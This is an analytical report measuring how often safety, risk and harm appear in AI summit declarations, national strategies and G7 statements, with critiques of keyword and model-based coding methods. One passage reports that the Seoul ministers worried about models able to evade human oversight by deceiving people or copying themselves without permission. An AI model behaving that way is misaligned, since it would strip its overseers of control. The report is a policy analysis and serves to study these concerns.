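| New Delhi Declaration, Feb 2026 | 92 | 891 | 0 (0) | 3 (3.4) | 0 (0) | 4 (4.5) | 6 (6.7) |
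| Paris Declaration, Nov 2026 | 9 governments, 9 companies | 877 | 7 (8.0) | 4 (4.6) | 15 (17.1) | 1 (1.1) | 4 (4.6) |

The fairest comparison uses the main declaration from each of the four summits. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations use "safe" and "safety" 27 times in total, and the Paris and New Delhi declarations use them 6 times. The rate falls from 14.9 to 3.6 per 1,000 words, a drop of 76%. Under the Poisson model, the 95% interval for the drop is 42% to 90%. Assuming moderate clustering of words (k = 5) widens the interval to between 16% and 93%, and under strong clustering (k = 1) the data would be compatible with no change. Counting "secure" and "security" as well still leaves a drop of about 60%, so security words did not make up for the decline.

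There is little support for the other half of the claim, that governments started talking about growth instead. "Growth", "innovation" and "opportunity" appear at almost the same rate in the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts, and Seoul's text has the highest rate in the series. Words about adoption did become more common. "Adopt" and "adoption" never appear in the Bletchley text but appear seven times in New Delhi's. This pattern was found by reading the texts rather than predicted in advance, so it still needs to be checked in other documents.

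Proper names account for the apparent rise in safety language between Bletchley and Seoul. Without names such as "AI Safety Summit" and "Frontier AI Safety Commitments", the rate is 12.3 per 1,000 for Bletchley and 11.7 for Seoul. Five of Seoul's twelve hits are versions of the summit's slogan, "safety, innovation and inclusivity".

The pattern is different for "risk" and "harm". Their rate in the leaders' texts had already fallen 70% between Bletchley and Seoul, six months before Trump won the US election. But the Seoul ministers used these words 12.4 times per 1,000 words the next day, so the leaders may have left discussion of the dangers to their ministers. An analyst who read only the leaders' declaration would date the decline too early.

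Other published counts show a much steeper fall. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, on sunilabraham.pages.dev, counts "safety" or "safe" 82 times for Bletchley, 38 for Seoul, 6 for Paris and 0 for New Delhi. The last two figures match the counts above, but the Bletchley Declaration contains the words only 15 times, so the 82 must include other documents. It also reports a drop of 84.2% from Seoul to Paris, whereas the drop between the two declarations is 50% in hits and 57% in rate. Its table lists no uses of "open" for New Delhi, although the declaration recommends "open-source AI applications".

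### What the declarations warned about

If officials had only changed their vocabulary, the later texts would describe the same dangers in other words. They don't.

The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The Seoul ministers were more specific, citing models that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and models with the ability or tendency to "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to work with companies on thresholds beyond which a risk would count as severe, with proposals due before the Paris summit.

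In the Paris statement, two of the six uses of "safe" and "safety" appear in long lists of adjectives ("ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"), and another is in the name of the Bletchley summit. The statement commends earlier cooperation on AI safety. The only thing it explicitly calls a risk is AI's effect on "information integrity". It does not mention weapons, hacking, loss of control or the thresholds from the Seoul summit.

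One sentence in the 2026 New Delhi declaration closely resembles one in the 2023 Bletchley declaration. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The New Delhi declaration does not define these security aspects.

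The companies' pledges changed in the same direction. At Seoul, developers promised to define intolerable risks and not to deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an account of the New Delhi meeting by the advisory firm DGA Group, reports that the pledge Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others signed there covers sharing anonymised data on jobs and skills and testing models in more languages. Multilingual testing has some bearing on safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. DGA also noted that participants discussed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control at length at side events, but that leaders hardly raised them in public. Counting safety terms in the declaration can't detect this shift of attention to the side events.

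A dictionary search can also miss content in the early texts. The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in any of the texts before November 2026, but the Bletchley Declaration uses "issues of control", and the Seoul ministers described the problem without naming it. An analyst who searched only for the now-standard phrase would wrongly conclude that governments first recognized the danger in late 2026.

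### More signatories, less safety

Across the six texts from the first four summits, the rate of "safe" and "safety" falls with every increase in the number of signatories. The two texts with 11 signatories have the highest rates, followed by the ministerial statement with 28, Bletchley with 29, Paris with 60 and New Delhi with 92.

One plausible reason is that a text needing 92 approvals can contain only what no signatory minds enough to block. India also wanted a long list of signatories, and it delayed publication by a day to collect more, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). DGA counted 89 endorsers in its February report, and the official list now has 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The steady growth of the summits could therefore have reduced safety language even if no government had changed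 its mind. Six texts are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of time.

Hosts also influence what a declaration covers, because they choose the summit's subject. Britain called a meeting about the dangers of frontier AI and named it a safety summit. France's text presents a platform for public-interest AI and an observatory for AI's energy use. India divided its declaration into seven themes, including skills, science and access to computing. The theme of security and trust takes up 102 of 891 words, or 11%. That outline left little room for safety, even if India's drafters had cared about it as much as Britain's.

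The invited countries also had different needs. For a government without domestic AI companies, affordable access to the technology is a more pressing problem than supervising frontier developers, so declarations that such governments helped write would probably put access first. The text would then reflect a different set of governments' priorities, even if no government had changed its own.

### Why the US and the UK refused to sign in Paris

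The two refusals to sign the February 2025 statement probably had different motives. Britain complained that the statement did too little on national security. The wording supports that complaint, since "security" never occurs and "secure" occurs only twice, both times among other adjectives. Britain therefore seems to have wanted the text to say more about dangers.

The American position is harder to interpret. According to the Times report mentioned earlier, the US had wanted no reference to existential risk. The final statement mentions neither existential risk nor any other catastrophic risk, yet the US still didn't sign. So safety language is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. The statement contains other things the administration disliked, including gender equality, linguistic diversity and support for new UN bodies on AI governance. Vance's speech at the summit was mostly an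 attack on regulation.

Both countries endorsed the New Delhi text a year later. It does not mention gender or the United Nations, and it drops the word "inclusive". "Voluntary" occurs ten times in 891 words. Brookings took the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the signature of a government that had refused to sign in Paris showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Both readings are consistent with the endorsement, and neither depends on safety. The same week, the US and India signed a declaration that promised an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

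Britain's endorsement is less consistent with its earlier complaint, because the New Delhi text does not mention national security either. Perhaps the government thought a purely voluntary text was not worth a quarrel with India. In November 2026 Britain signed the new Paris declaration, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control at some length. The three decisions suggest that the government wanted stronger content but did not always insist on it.

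Counting both refusals in Paris as retreats from safety would misclassify Britain's, so anyone who codes summit behaviour should record the stated reason and the disputed wording with each refusal.

### How "safe" left the New Delhi draft

India's plans at first included the word "safe". One of the summit's seven working groups, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs, was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Another group's name, "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", became "Access for Social Empowerment". DGA Group reports that negotiators also renamed a proposed collection of testing tools from "AI Safety Commons" to "Trusted AI Commons", and that some provisions seem to have been softened under external pressure, though it does not name the source.

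Two EU documents help to date the change. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that the Council's secretariat sent to national delegations on 10 February 2026. It already lacked the words "safe", "safety", "risk" and "harm". The Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) contains the 13 February version, which has the same wording. The final text differs from both only in small edits. Editors corrected "complimentarily" and "will work to fostering", changed "centered" to "centred", added a comma and deleted a placeholder for the number of countries.

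The drafters had thus removed the word at least nine days before the leaders met. Neither a last-minute edit at the summit nor the speeches there can explain the removal. If the pressure that DGA describes came from abroad, it must have come earlier.

The drafts also make a significance test almost pointless for this text, because they are direct evidence that people replaced "safe" in a heading and "safety" in a project's name. At the Paris rate of 7.5 uses of "safe" and "safety" per 1,000 words, a text of 891 words would contain about 6.7, and the chance of none would be about 0.1% under the Poisson model, or 13% with strong clustering. People apparently removed little of the content about tools, since the declaration still describes a shared collection of benchmarks and best practices. Either they removed the content about dangers or the drafts never contained any.

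A study based on press coverage would find safety language in a declaration that has none. MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) described the draft as an agreement to make AI "safe and trustworthy", but the draft's word is "secure". AFP found a cautious tone on "AI safety risks" in the final declaration.

### The G7 before and after its prosperity statement

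The G7 has had nearly the same members throughout, so growth in the number of signatories can't explain changes in its texts. Kraus traces the G7's discussion of AI back to a 1982 address by François Mitterrand, after which the group barely mentioned the subject for more than thirty years. In 2016 a joint declaration recognised the value of research on AI and robotics. In 2018, at Charlevoix in Canada, leaders adopted a mostly optimistic vision of AI and committed to encouraging industry to address issues including safety, security, bias and misuse. In 2019 they mentioned possible effects on privacy and democracy. Leaders gave AI little attention at the 2021 and 2022 summits.

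After ChatGPT's release, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. It produced principles and a code of conduct for developers, which covers tests for biological threats and for models that might replicate themselves. In 2024, Pope Francis called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the leaders' summit in Apulia, and ministers wrote a plan for "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" at work. Canada held the presidency again in 2025, and Kraus did not find the word "safety" in that year's statement on prosperity.

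The G7 statement and its annex do not contain the word "safety". "Safe" occurs once, in the name of the 2024 plan. "Risk" also occurs once, and refers to the danger that poorer countries will miss out on AI. If G7 texts on AI normally used "safety" 3 times per 1,000 words, the chance that a text of 1,780 words would not use it at all is 0.5% under a Poisson model. The chance is 2.6% if occurrences of the word cluster moderately, and 16% if they cluster strongly. These figures depend on the assumed rate of 3 per 1,000 words, and the right rate for a G7 text about economic growth is unknown.

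The result depends more on the choice of earlier document than on chance. A code of conduct for developers consists largely of precautions, so almost any leaders' statement would have less safety language. The Charlevoix vision is a fairer comparison, because it too was a leaders' text with an optimistic theme and a Canadian host. Measured against it, the G7 went from including safety in one list to not mentioning it, a much smaller decline than the one from 2023. Kraus himself describes the sequence as a full circle.

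The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" had become standard in diplomatic texts about AI. It appears in the Seoul declaration, the Paris statement and the title of a UN resolution. In June 2025, the G7 leaders instead wrote "secure, responsible, and trustworthy", and the New Delhi declaration has "secure, trustworthy and robust". Both versions keep three adjectives but drop "safe", which is unlikely to be accidental.

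The G7 statement refers to harm indirectly. It aims for AI that "mitigates negative externalities" (unintended harms to others) and uses that term four times, twice about AI in general and twice about energy. A search for "harm" misses all four. They are too vague to count as a discussion of any particular danger, but a reader coding the passages would have to consider them.

The G7 series in the table ends in 2025. The group discussed AI again at Evian in 2026, and the Paris declaration of that November lists the Evian meeting among the efforts it builds on.

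### The texts of autumn 2026

In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Commission backed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* attributes it to the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The call concerns human control over the most capable models, although its title contains none of the words in the table. That topic was central at Bletchley but missing from the Paris and New Delhi declarations.

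The call led to further texts, including the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which cites it. The declaration makes a useful comparison with the Paris statement of February 2025, issued 21 months earlier, because France hosted both meetings and the texts are of similar length. The rate of "safe" and "safety" hardly differs, at 7.5 in the earlier text and 8.0 in the later one. The rate of "risk" and "harm" is more than thirteen times as high in the later text, and close to Bletchley's. A count of "safety" alone would miss this increase.

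The newer text is also more concrete than any earlier declaration. Developers commit to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down a model, even during training. Governments commit to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. All parties agree to publish evaluation results that aren't sensitive and to share information about serious incidents. The text still has economic aims. Its stated ambition is to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", and its opening describes AI as an unprecedented driver of progress. Safety returned to the declarations as a condition for spreading AI, much as British ministers had presented it.

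The list of signatories matters at least as much as the text. The nine governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The US, China and India did not sign, although all three joined the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. Google and Meta are not among the nine companies.

The new text comes from a smaller group, and seven of its nine governments had also endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February. That declaration never uses the word "risk", while the November text uses "risk" and "harm" fifteen times. Either the seven became more worried in between, which the accidents of that summer would explain, or they had been willing to sign something stronger all along and India's long list of signatories prevented it. Britain's complaint in 2025 suggests that the second explanation is true for at least one of them. Under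 either explanation, the New Delhi text is a poor guide to what these governments thought.

The UN's Special Summit on AI Safety, held in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, had a wider group of participants. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports his warning that humanity needs such oversight to keep control of the technology. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, saw this as a response to the September call.

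The summit and its outcome document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, both have "safety" in their names. According to Xinhua's summary, the Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of processors, and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. These had been the concerns at New Delhi, and they now appeared under a safety heading. Titles are therefore an unreliable guide to whether a text is about safety. The November Call to Action was in large part about development, while a safety text from September did not have "safety" in its title.

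Two days after Bridgetown, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the US and the EU had both objected. The resolution would confirm the UN as a forum where governments discuss civilian AI. The US objection was expected. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that Trump had told the General Assembly in September that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But the European Commission had backed the call for control of frontier models two months before the EU objected to this draft. The vote was about where governments should discuss AI, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous they think it is.

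The autumn texts therefore reverse the trend among the governments that signed them, though no text from that autumn was signed by both the US and China. The trend has not reversed in the summit series itself, where the latest declaration is still New Delhi's. The next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027, will allow the first like-for-like comparison since safety language returned.

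## National strategies, action plans and laws

A government writes its national strategy alone, whereas a summit declaration has to satisfy every government that signs it. If ministers care less about safety than they used to, the change should therefore be easier to see in strategies than in declarations. But governments publish strategies years apart and for different purposes, so two strategies from the same country may cover the same subject and have little else in common.

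### Four British documents

Conservative ministers published a National AI Strategy in September 2021 and a white paper on regulation in March 2023. Labour ministers followed with the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025 and a progress update a year later.

The 2021 strategy covered safety under the last of its three pillars, on governing AI effectively. There the government stated that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a very capable AI whose goals differ from people's. Few official documents of the time mentioned a graver danger, but a simple search for "safety" would miss the sentence because it doesn't contain the word. The 2023 white paper listed "safety, security and robustness" first among five principles for regulators. But the same paper put growth ahead of emerging risks, so the order of the list is weak evidence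 that the government prioritised safety.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) at the request of the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. The government later published a progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), subtitled "One Year On". The table gives hand counts for both documents, including headings but not contents lists or footnotes. Word totals are approximate, and rates per 1,000 words are in brackets.

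| | Plan, Jan 2025 | Update, Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,500 | 3,800 |
| "Safety" | 14 (1.9) | 4 (1.1) |
| of which the institute's name | 3 | 0 |
| "Safe" | 5 (0.7) | 8 (2.1) |
| "Safe" and "safety" together | 19 (2.5) | 12 (3.2) |
| The same without the institute's name | 16 (2.1) | 12 (3.2) |
| "Risk" | 9 (1.2) | 3 (0.8) |
| Share of text in the part on regulation, safety and assurance | 10% | 12% |

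The rate of the word "safety" fell by more than 40% in a year, but the combined rate of "safety" and "safe" rose by about 25%. Chance could explain either result. Under the Poisson model, the 95% interval for the combined change runs from a fall of 39% to a rise of 157%.

The institute's new name accounts for the fall in "safety". Clifford's plan appeared a month before the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and three of the plan's 14 hits for "safety" are the old name. The update refers to a "security institute" three times. If the institute had kept its old name, the update would have had three more hits for "safety" and a rate of 1.8 per 1,000 words, compared with 1.9 the year before. Ministers also did not start to describe the dangers of AI as security problems. All four uses of "security" in the update refer to the institute or to the National Cyber Security Centre.

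Most hits for "safe" don't concern danger, and all five in the plan describe development, innovation or adoption, as in "safe, effective and swift AI adoption". Counting "risk" is even more misleading, because Clifford usually means the risk of doing too little with AI, or risks that the government should be willing to take. At most three of the nine uses concern harm from the technology or threats to it.

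Fortune magazine counted two of the plan's 50 recommendations as devoted to safety, which is right on a strict reading. Recommendation 23 is to support and expand the safety institute. Recommendation 29 is to pay for tools that check whether AI systems work as their makers claim, partly through grants for safety research. A looser reading could add recommendation 26, on "safe AI innovation", and recommendation 5, on the security of data centres, which makes four, or 8%. A keyword search also finds four, but a different set, which includes recommendation 20, on headhunting, where the institute is mentioned only as a success in attracting talent. Any such count also gives equal weight to expanding a national institute and appointing "AI Sector Champions".

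Safety words became, if anything, slightly more common between the two documents, but these numbers don't capture a more important change. In recommendation 23, Clifford also called it essential to make clear quickly how the government would regulate frontier models. The update does not mention the regulation of frontier models. It describes the institute's testing, a fund for assurance tools and several regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under supervision and with looser rules.

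### Biden's order and Trump's plan

President Biden's October 2023 executive order and President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan are hard to compare by counting words. The order gives agencies instructions and deadlines, whereas the plan lists recommended policies. The order also has "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title and repeats that phrase throughout, so a count of "safe" would partly reflect the repetition, much as the British count partly reflects the name of an institute.

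The position of safety is easier to compare, and it was clearly demoted between Biden's order and Trump's plan. The first of the order's eight principles is that AI must be safe and secure, and its first set of instructions to agencies covers the same subject, ahead of innovation, workers and civil rights. Trump's plan has three pillars, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and none of them is about safety.

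Much of the technical work remained in those pillars. Under innovation, the plan recommends research on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), control, and robustness (keeping a system reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions). It also recommends expanding the evaluation of AI systems. The infrastructure pillar covers secure design and the response to AI incidents. The pillar on diplomacy and security includes government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and measures to stop people from using AI to make pathogens. These passages' headings lack the word "safety", so an analyst who searched for it would seriously underestimate how much the plan deals with preventing harm.

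Adding "evaluation", "interpretability" and "robustness" to the dictionary is a sensible correction if the analyst also counts them in Biden's order, which called for considerable testing too. The two documents differ more in their scope and in what they require of companies. Trump's plan relies on partnership with developers instead of the reporting duties Biden imposed, and it rejects diversity and misinformation as subjects for guidance on AI risks. The US therefore narrowed its idea of safety and gave it less prominence, but continued to plan for the dangers that idea still covered.

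### Seventy-four national strategies

Two countries are a small sample, and both have large AI companies or well-known institutes. For *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) looked for AI strategies in 205 states and found that 95 had one. They coded 74 strategies that were public and in English, including some updates of earlier ones. They read the strategies once to list the goals, approaches and principles in them, then again to mark whether each strategy contained each item.

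Most of the 74 strategies have several goals in common. Support for national research appears in 71, ethical use of AI in 68, and becoming a leader in AI in 59. Human rights appear as a goal in only 23 and national security in 15. The coding records only whether a goal is present, so one sentence about ethics counts as much as a chapter. The figure of 68 therefore shows that governments think a strategy should mention ethics, but not how much they care about it. Faveri and Bhasin themselves warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without matching commitments.

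The collection is a poor basis for statements about change because the strategies are spread unevenly over the years. There are 3 from 2017, 18 from 2019, 5 from 2022, 12 from 2024 and 5 from 2025. If a third of the strategies in every year mentioned some topic, a graph of totals would show six in 2019 and one or two in 2025, which would look like a collapse in interest. Percentages would not fix this, since a single strategy from 2025 would move that year's figure by 20 points. Faveri and Bhasin make the same objection to their own graphs.

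Faveri and Bhasin observe that most major economies have updated their first AI strategies or are doing so, and that the second generation gives more weight to safety frameworks, computing power and control over data. This goes against the idea of a retreat from safety, but it is only an informed impression. They have not measured the change because the list of codes has no entry for safety frameworks, which they propose adding in future work.

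### From ethics to enforcement in the EU

In *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) analysed eight European Union documents from 2019 to 2025 with BERTopic, a topic model (a program that groups similar passages without a fixed list of terms). BERTopic converts each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, clusters sentences with similar numbers, and lists the most characteristic words of each cluster. It produced 227 clusters. Two of the researchers named the clusters independently and settled their differences in a joint session, which left 100 distinct themes. About 14% of the clusters made too little sense to name.

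The early documents focus on ethical AI, data governance and risks to vulnerable groups. Those written after the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 deal mainly with enforcement, documentation and the duties of each company in the supply chain. Risk and data protection are prominent throughout, while the environment and the future of work receive less attention over time.

This comparison has a serious weakness because the early and later texts are different kinds of document. The four early texts are recommendations and guidelines from an expert group that advised the European Commission. The later ones are the Act, two sets of Commission guidelines on applying it, and a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Advisers can only recommend, but a law has to specify who must do what, so the vocabulary would have shifted from ethics to compliance even if concern about AI had stayed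 the same. The collection also has no texts from 2021 to 2023, so the model can't show when the change happened.

A count of "ethical" or "trustworthy" would fall between the expert guidelines and the Act, but this shift, even if real, isn't a retreat from safety, because the EU had replaced advice with legal duties. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, extended the work to 13 documents, including texts from the OECD, UNESCO and the United Nations. They call the change a "regulatory turn" and find a new focus on safety in the EU's regulatory documents. They also think that the EU's attention narrowed to technical and legal matters, and that accountability became a less prominent theme. They warn that institutions agree on words such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" while attaching different values to them, a warning that applies to every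 count in this field.

Neither study can settle whether the EU shifted its emphasis towards growth, because neither includes the Commission's 2025 AI Continent Action Plan, which Faveri and Bhasin treat as the EU's regional strategy. The EU texts in both studies come from the series that runs from the expert guidelines to the AI Act.

### African strategies and aspirational language

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, decided that African governments' documents were too few and too varied for topic modelling. Instead, they read AI strategies from 13 countries and the African Union, and 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026.

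All 14 strategies received high ratings for their emphasis on development. Their safety ratings vary much more: Nigeria and Morocco are rated high, four other countries and the African Union medium to high, South Africa medium, and the remaining six countries low. The strategies mostly cover near-term dangers, such as disinformation, biased software and lost jobs, and give little attention to concentration of power or the risks of more capable frontier systems.

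Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often contain aspirational language that goes beyond what a government can carry out soon. Their ratings give some support to this. Nine countries and the African Union have ratings for both strategies and public statements. Four of the countries have a lower safety rating for their statements than for their strategies, with Ethiopia dropping from medium-high to low. Only South Africa has a higher rating for its statements. Governments are expected to mention risks in a strategy, so a strategy may make a government look more concerned about safety than an ordinary speech does. The ratings are less useful for separating plans from aspirations, because 13 of the 14 strategies received the top mark for institutional detail.

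The study describes how much these governments care about safety compared with development, but doesn't measure whether this has changed. It is still a useful corrective, because a government that never wrote much about safety had little to drop. The Gulf strategies suggest that this is true well beyond Africa.

### Coding passages for meaning

Coding passages by what they are about, instead of by which words they contain, would solve most of these problems. The largest attempt uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards that Arnold, Schiff and colleagues set up at Georgetown and Purdue universities and describe in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. Researchers at MIT used a language model to compare AGORA's documents with a list of 24 risks from AI. They began with more than 950 documents and had passed 1,000 by April 2026, according to CSET's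 *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

A document receives a score from 1 to 3 for each risk. It scores 1 if it doesn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences and without specific measures, and 3 if it sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more. The document has to discuss the risk itself, so a description of an oversight board doesn't count as covering "governance failure" unless the text explains how the board might fail.

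In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) applied these scores to 684 US federal documents. They separated breadth, the share of documents that mention a risk, from depth, the share of those mentions that reach a score of 3. Security flaws, lack of robustness and governance failures had the most coverage. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it reached a score of 3.

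A test of the retreat needs to measure breadth and depth separately. If governments were mentioning safety only for show, breadth would hold steady while depth fell, and a word count might show no change. But Hung and colleagues pooled documents from January 2020 to January 2026, a period that covers parts of three presidential terms, so their published results can't show when a shift happened within it. The documents also include bills that Congress never passed, so a year with many bills would look like a year of great concern regardless of what the government did.

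The reliability of the coding is uncertain. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* chose its model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. Even a model that matched the reviewers on all six documents could, at the usual 95% confidence level, misread up to 39% of documents in general. At least one error reached the results. "Governance failure" ranked among the most covered risks, but according to a note in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the model did not interpret that category well enough for the finding to be reliable.

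*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies describe AI risks, reports better figures for a related task. It used the same list of 24 risks but a different model, GPT-5.2. On whether a passage acknowledged any risk, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and human coders, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between the humans. Agreement on which risks a passage mentioned was lower. On average, the model and a human coder agreed on 51% to 76% of the risks that either had named, and pairs of humans agreed on 48% to 64%. On this evidence, the model is about as reliable as a human coder, though human coders aren't very reliable at this task. Company reports are also easier to collect in a standard form than laws.

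Models seem to be worse at judging how thoroughly a text addresses a subject. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) compared a model's scores for the similarity of safety documents with those of human experts. The model's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 1 to 2 points on a five-point scale, while the experts largely agreed with one another. The MIT scores may have the same problem, because the measure of depth depends on the step from 2 to 3, which is a judgement of degree.

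*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores a proposal on five aims, including "safety and security" and "national security". Each aim has a rubric, a weighted list of provisions. For safety and security, testing requirements make up 25% of the score and whistleblower protection 10%. For each provision, the software splits the document into overlapping 200-word passages and measures how close in meaning the best-matching passage is.

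The tool put 73 of 91 model policies (80%) in the same category as the researchers had. This tests consistency more than reliability, because the researchers had used the same 91 policies to build the rubrics. They also ran the tool on 883 documents from AGORA. Its results were similar to those of two commercial language models for most aims, but the three differed on whether a document was about safety or national security.

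Much of the argument about a retreat from safety depends on the distinction between safety and national security. The 20 policies that Carvão and colleagues had picked as models of safety and security scored 53.3 on average for that aim and 54.7 for national security. They think the overlap reflects AI policy itself, since protection against cyberattacks serves both purposes, and they are probably right. The score might therefore hardly change if a government rewrote a safety policy as a security policy. The scoring tool could help to show that content survived a change of vocabulary, but it could not detect the change. It also doesn't register what a law does about a subject, so a bill to abolish safety audits could score about as high as a bill to require them.

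In a comparison over time, the choice of coder matters as much as the choice of documents. When Carvão and colleagues gave the rubrics to commercial models, Gemini and Grok scored the EU's Digital Markets Act at 100 for competition policy and close to zero for industrial policy. Their own tool scored it at 50 for competition policy and 39 for industrial policy. An analyst who coded the 2023 documents with one model and the 2026 documents with a newer one could mistake the difference between models for a change in policy. The safe procedure is to recode the documents from every year with the same model and instructions.

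### When safety is in another document

All these comparisons face the objection that governments spread AI policy across several documents. A growth plan may say little about safety because a regulator's guidance or a defence strategy covers it. Faveri and Bhasin suggest this is one reason only 15 of 74 strategies have national security as a goal, and point to Canada's 2026 defence industrial strategy, which deals with AI throughout. Their definition of a national strategy excludes documents on a single sector. Hung and colleagues add that AGORA usually leaves out general laws, so consumer protection law or the rules of a particular industry may still cover a risk that gets little coverage there.

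This is a good objection to treating a single document as a government's whole policy. It also applies to the years when safety language was common, since a declaration from a safety summit naturally contains a lot of it.

The objection holds only if another document covering safety is in force. In Britain in January 2025, this was partly true. The 2023 white paper's principles still applied, and Clifford's growth plan could leave model testing to the AI Safety Institute. But Labour's long-postponed law for frontier developers did not yet exist, so the plan had no other document to rely on for that subject.

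The defence is weaker for the US. Trump had rescinded Biden's order six months before the Action Plan appeared, and the April 2025 guidance that Brookings cited covers federal agencies' own use of AI, not most of what private developers do. The plan therefore had to address safety itself, and its recommendations on evaluation and robustness suggest that its drafters knew this. Its omissions are therefore better evidence of American priorities than the omissions in Clifford's plan are of British ones.

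## Ministers' speeches and parliamentary debates

Ministers speak about AI in public many times a year, so their speeches can help date a change in emphasis between two strategies. Speeches also have named speakers, so an analyst can check whether one minister changed emphasis or a new minister arrived with different interests. Fewer people usually have to agree on the wording of a speech than on that of a strategy, which passes through every department with a stake in it.

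The wording is still carefully considered. In November 2026, Andy Burnham, who had become British prime minister that July, gave MPs a stark warning about AI. He said he had taken considerable advice beforehand and was not making off-the-cuff comments, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

Speeches also vary for reasons that have little to do with policy. Ministers talk about investment to investors and treaties to diplomats. They try to win applause at party conferences, and they face awkward questions from select committees, which are groups of MPs that each examine a department or subject. Ministers will probably talk about cyberattacks in the week after one happens, and a new prime minister can change the tone of speeches before changing any policy.

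### Building a series from GOV.UK and Hansard

GOV.UK, the British government's website, has a separate category for speeches. Each page gives the speaker and date, and many are labelled as either a transcript or a script written before delivery. Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament, is close to verbatim, although its editors remove repetitions and obvious slips. It names the speaker of every contribution.

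GOV.UK speeches and Hansard miss some of the most important statements. Ministers address party conferences as politicians, so the parties and the press normally publish those speeches, not GOV.UK. LabourList, a news site about the Labour Party, printed the full text of Burnham's speech in *Andy Burnham addresses party conference for the first time as Prime Minister* (2026). Select committees publish transcripts of evidence separately from Hansard's record of debates. A series built only from GOV.UK speeches and Hansard would therefore omit both Burnham's conference speech of September 2026 and his evidence to MPs two months later. The analyst should add conference speeches and committee evidence for every year, including years without notable statements.

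An analyst should also collect speeches on other subjects, whether or not they mention AI, because a prime minister's omission of AI is evidence of its salience to the government. One example is Burnham's *PM statement to the House of Commons* (2026), which set out the direction of his government on 1 September and began with his tour of the UK and a visit to Ukraine.

The next step is to find the passages about AI. The search should be case-sensitive and somebody should read a sample of the results, since in a farming debate "AI" may mean avian influenza or artificial insemination. The AI passages then serve as the denominator:

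safety share = AI passages about preventing harm ÷ all AI passages

Suppose that 10,000 contributions in one year include 100 passages about AI, 40 of them about preventing harm. Two years later, another 10,000 contributions include 400 passages about AI, 80 of them about preventing harm. The number of safety passages has doubled, but their share of AI passages has fallen from 40% to 20%. Someone who counted only the safety passages would report growing concern and miss that safety had become a smaller part of the discussion about AI.

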